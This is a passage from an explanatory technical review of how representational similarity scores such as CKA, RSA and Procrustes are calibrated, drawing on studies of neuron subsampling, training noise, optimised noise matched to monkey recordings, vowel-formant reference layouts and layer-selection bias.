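They treat a recording as N random mixtures of the population's activity. Under this assumption, one can estimate the CKA between a population with r effective dimensions and a recording of that same population:

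CKA ≈ √(N / (N + r + 1))

The correct value is 1, but with r = 20 the formula gives 0.70 for 20 neurons and 0.95 for 200. These values are too low because a small sample distorts the principal components. The strongest components change little, but the weaker ones mix with each other until they no longer resemble those of the population.

This is compatible with the finding that width inflates scores, because the two studies estimate different quantities. Kang and colleagues keep the stimuli fixed and estimate what the score would be with every neuron. Gröger and colleagues estimate how far a limited set of inputs moves the score from its value with unlimited inputs. Shuffling can estimate how much similarity arises by chance, but it can't recover the similarity lost because neurons are missing.

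To correct for the missing neurons, Kang and colleagues assume that the variances of the population's components follow a power law, and estimate how fast they decline. From this they calculate how much the components have mixed, then search for the population similarity that best explains the recorded one. In tests on recordings from primate visual cortex, the correction recovered much of the lost similarity. But it can recover only the leading components, and they assume that averaging over repeated trials has already removed most of the measurement noise.

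Noise in the training data is different, because it changes the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. For two-layer linear networks, they derived the correlation ρ between the learned input weights. If α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and R is the ratio of signal to noise, then

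ρ = R / (R + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

ρ = αR / (R + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1

With R = 10, ρ is 0.53 at α = 0.7, falls to 0 as α approaches 1, and rises to 0.91 at α = 2. Near α = 1, the network has barely enough freedom to fit every example exactly, so its weights depend heavily on the noise. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks trained on real data when they measured how well neighbours in one representation predict neighbours in the other. A low score near that point is correct, and calibration should not remove it. Some networks that generalised better also had less similar representations.

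### Noise optimised to look like a brain

Even when a score's zero is known, a reader still needs to know how high the score must be to mean something. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise of the same size as a recording from a monkey's brain and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with the recording. Along the way, they trained a linear classifier on the artificial data to read out something the real neurons encode, such as whether the monkey was attending to the colour or the motion of moving dots. They counted a score as good once the classifier's advantage over guessing reached 90 percent of the advantage achieved with the real recording.

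The score needed on one recording ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For an angular version of Procrustes, in which 1 means identical, a score above 0.5 could be enough on that recording, but on a second recording it had to be above 0.8. On the second recording, the classifier was worse at telling colour trials from motion trials with artificial data than with the real neurons, even when the artificial data had a CKA near 1. Linear regression had the same problem when Cloos and colleagues fitted it without regularisation or held-out data, as did some regularised versions tested on held-out conditions.

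The optimisation reproduced the strongest principal component first, and under CKA the weaker ones followed only when the score was already very high. Cloos and colleagues explain this by calculating what happens when noise of equal variance replaces a single component. If λ is that component's variance, the loss is approximately

- CKA: λ² / (sum of all squared variances)
- Procrustes cosine: λ / (sum of all variances)

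The two patterns in Y have variances 9 and 1. Losing the weaker one again leaves CKA at 0.99, but the cosine falls to 0.90, or 0.71 on the angular scale.

Cloos and colleagues also optimised two scores at once to find which combinations were possible. On the recording they tested, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but the reverse was not true. This is compatible with Yamins and Nayebi's theorem that near-perfect CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit, but the example above shows that a CKA of 0.99 may not be close enough to perfect.

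These data sets prove that a representation can score highly while missing a variable, but they do not show how often this happens in trained networks. Unlike the optimised noise, a network trained on the monkey's task has to encode the relevant variables. Cloos and colleagues also acknowledge that the order in which components appear depends on the optimisation method as well as the measure.

### Vowels as an external reference

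Researchers have more fixed points if they know how the inputs themselves are arranged. Khaous and Wisniewski used vowels, each of which has a characteristic position in a plane whose axes are the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. These resonances, called formants, roughly track the height and front-to-back position of the tongue. Standard signal processing can measure them from a recording without using any of the models under comparison, and the distances between vowels in the plane can then serve as the target for RSA.

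Khaous and Wisniewski did this for 27 representations in 15 languages, with 5 to 28 vowel categories per language. The table gives the median score for each kind of representation:

| Representation | RSA with the vowel layout |
|---|---|
| The layout compared with itself | 0.99997 |
| Eight pretrained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Three sets of spectral features, computed without learning | 0.85 |
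| Four neural codecs, which compress sound | 0.84 |
| The four lowest formants as raw numbers | 0.76 |
| Nine untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A vision model given pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 0.33 |

On this scale, a score of 0.87 falls between spectral features, which require no training, and a typical pretrained model. Pretrained models score 0.047 higher than spectral features, which is 9.4 percent of the distance from an untrained network to a perfect score. An untrained speech network reaches 0.50 because its architecture preserves some of the acoustics. Estimating chance by shuffling the vowels would put it near zero for RSA, so a result could be far above chance without reflecting anything learned.

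Khaous and Wisniewski call the layout an external reference rather than a ground truth because it is itself a measurement. It was highly repeatable, with a median split-half reliability of 0.997, but a consistent error in tracking the formants would appear in both halves of the recordings. The layout also does not define what a speech model should encode. A model that also represented the speaker's identity or the neighbouring consonants might score lower but be more useful.

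### Which vowels to compare

The choice between RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes made little difference to the overall ranking. The table gives the rank correlations between their rankings, first for all 27 representations and then without the untrained networks and the vision model:

| Measures | All 27 | Without these controls | Without controls, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
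| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Much of the agreement among the three measures arises because trained models are easy to distinguish from controls. The measures are also closely related, so their agreement provides little evidence about CCA or regression.

The choice of vowels mattered more. Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories and compared HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, with a set of spectral features. With five vowels, HuBERT's average lead was 0.0545, but two random subsets gave leads that differed by 0.146 on average. The number of vowels had almost no effect on the average lead, but a large effect on how much it varied:

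| Vowels in the subset | Average lead | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

If the leads were normally distributed, about a third of the five-vowel subsets would put the spectral features ahead of HuBERT, but fewer than 1 percent of the 20-vowel subsets would. Five vowels have only ten distances between them, and a rank correlation over ten numbers is unstable whatever they measure. The figure of 0.146 therefore reflects the instability of small sets more than the general effect of the choice of inputs. That choice still matters with larger sets. With 14 vowels, the lead differed by 0.053 between subsets at the 25th and 75th percentiles, slightly more than the benefit of pretraining.

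Rankings were more stable than the size of the gaps. Without the controls, the rankings from two random subsets of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84 on average, but those from subsets of five correlated at only 0.31. Researchers can't easily predict which subsets will distort the comparison. Four statistics describing how a subset covers the vowel plane explained only about a tenth of the variation in the lead, so Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category used. Stimuli chosen to separate models, like the optimised faces described earlier, need a full description for the same reason.

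Seemingly routine decisions also favoured some representations over others. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03. In Polish, the spectral features led the pretrained model by 0.047 with every vowel included, but by only 0.002 without vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds. Comparisons between languages were especially sensitive to these decisions. When RSA's distance measure was changed, the new ranking of languages correlated with the old one at only 0.43.

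Choosing the best layer adds the depth problem described by Gröger and colleagues, because a pretrained model with 25 layers has 25 chances to match the vowel layout, while a set of spectral features has one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this choice accounts for 46 percent of the pretrained models' reported margin.

They found a larger effect with dSprites, a collection of images generated from known factors, so the correct arrangement is exact. Across nine test conditions, the average scores were:

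| Representation | Best layer | Same relative depth for every model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| CLIP, a Transformer trained on captioned images | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2, a self-supervised Transformer | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Raw pixels | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At a fixed depth, the raw pixels did better than all three trained networks. This is probably because changing a simple shape's position or size directly changes which pixels are lit, whereas training networks to recognise objects can make them less sensitive to such changes.
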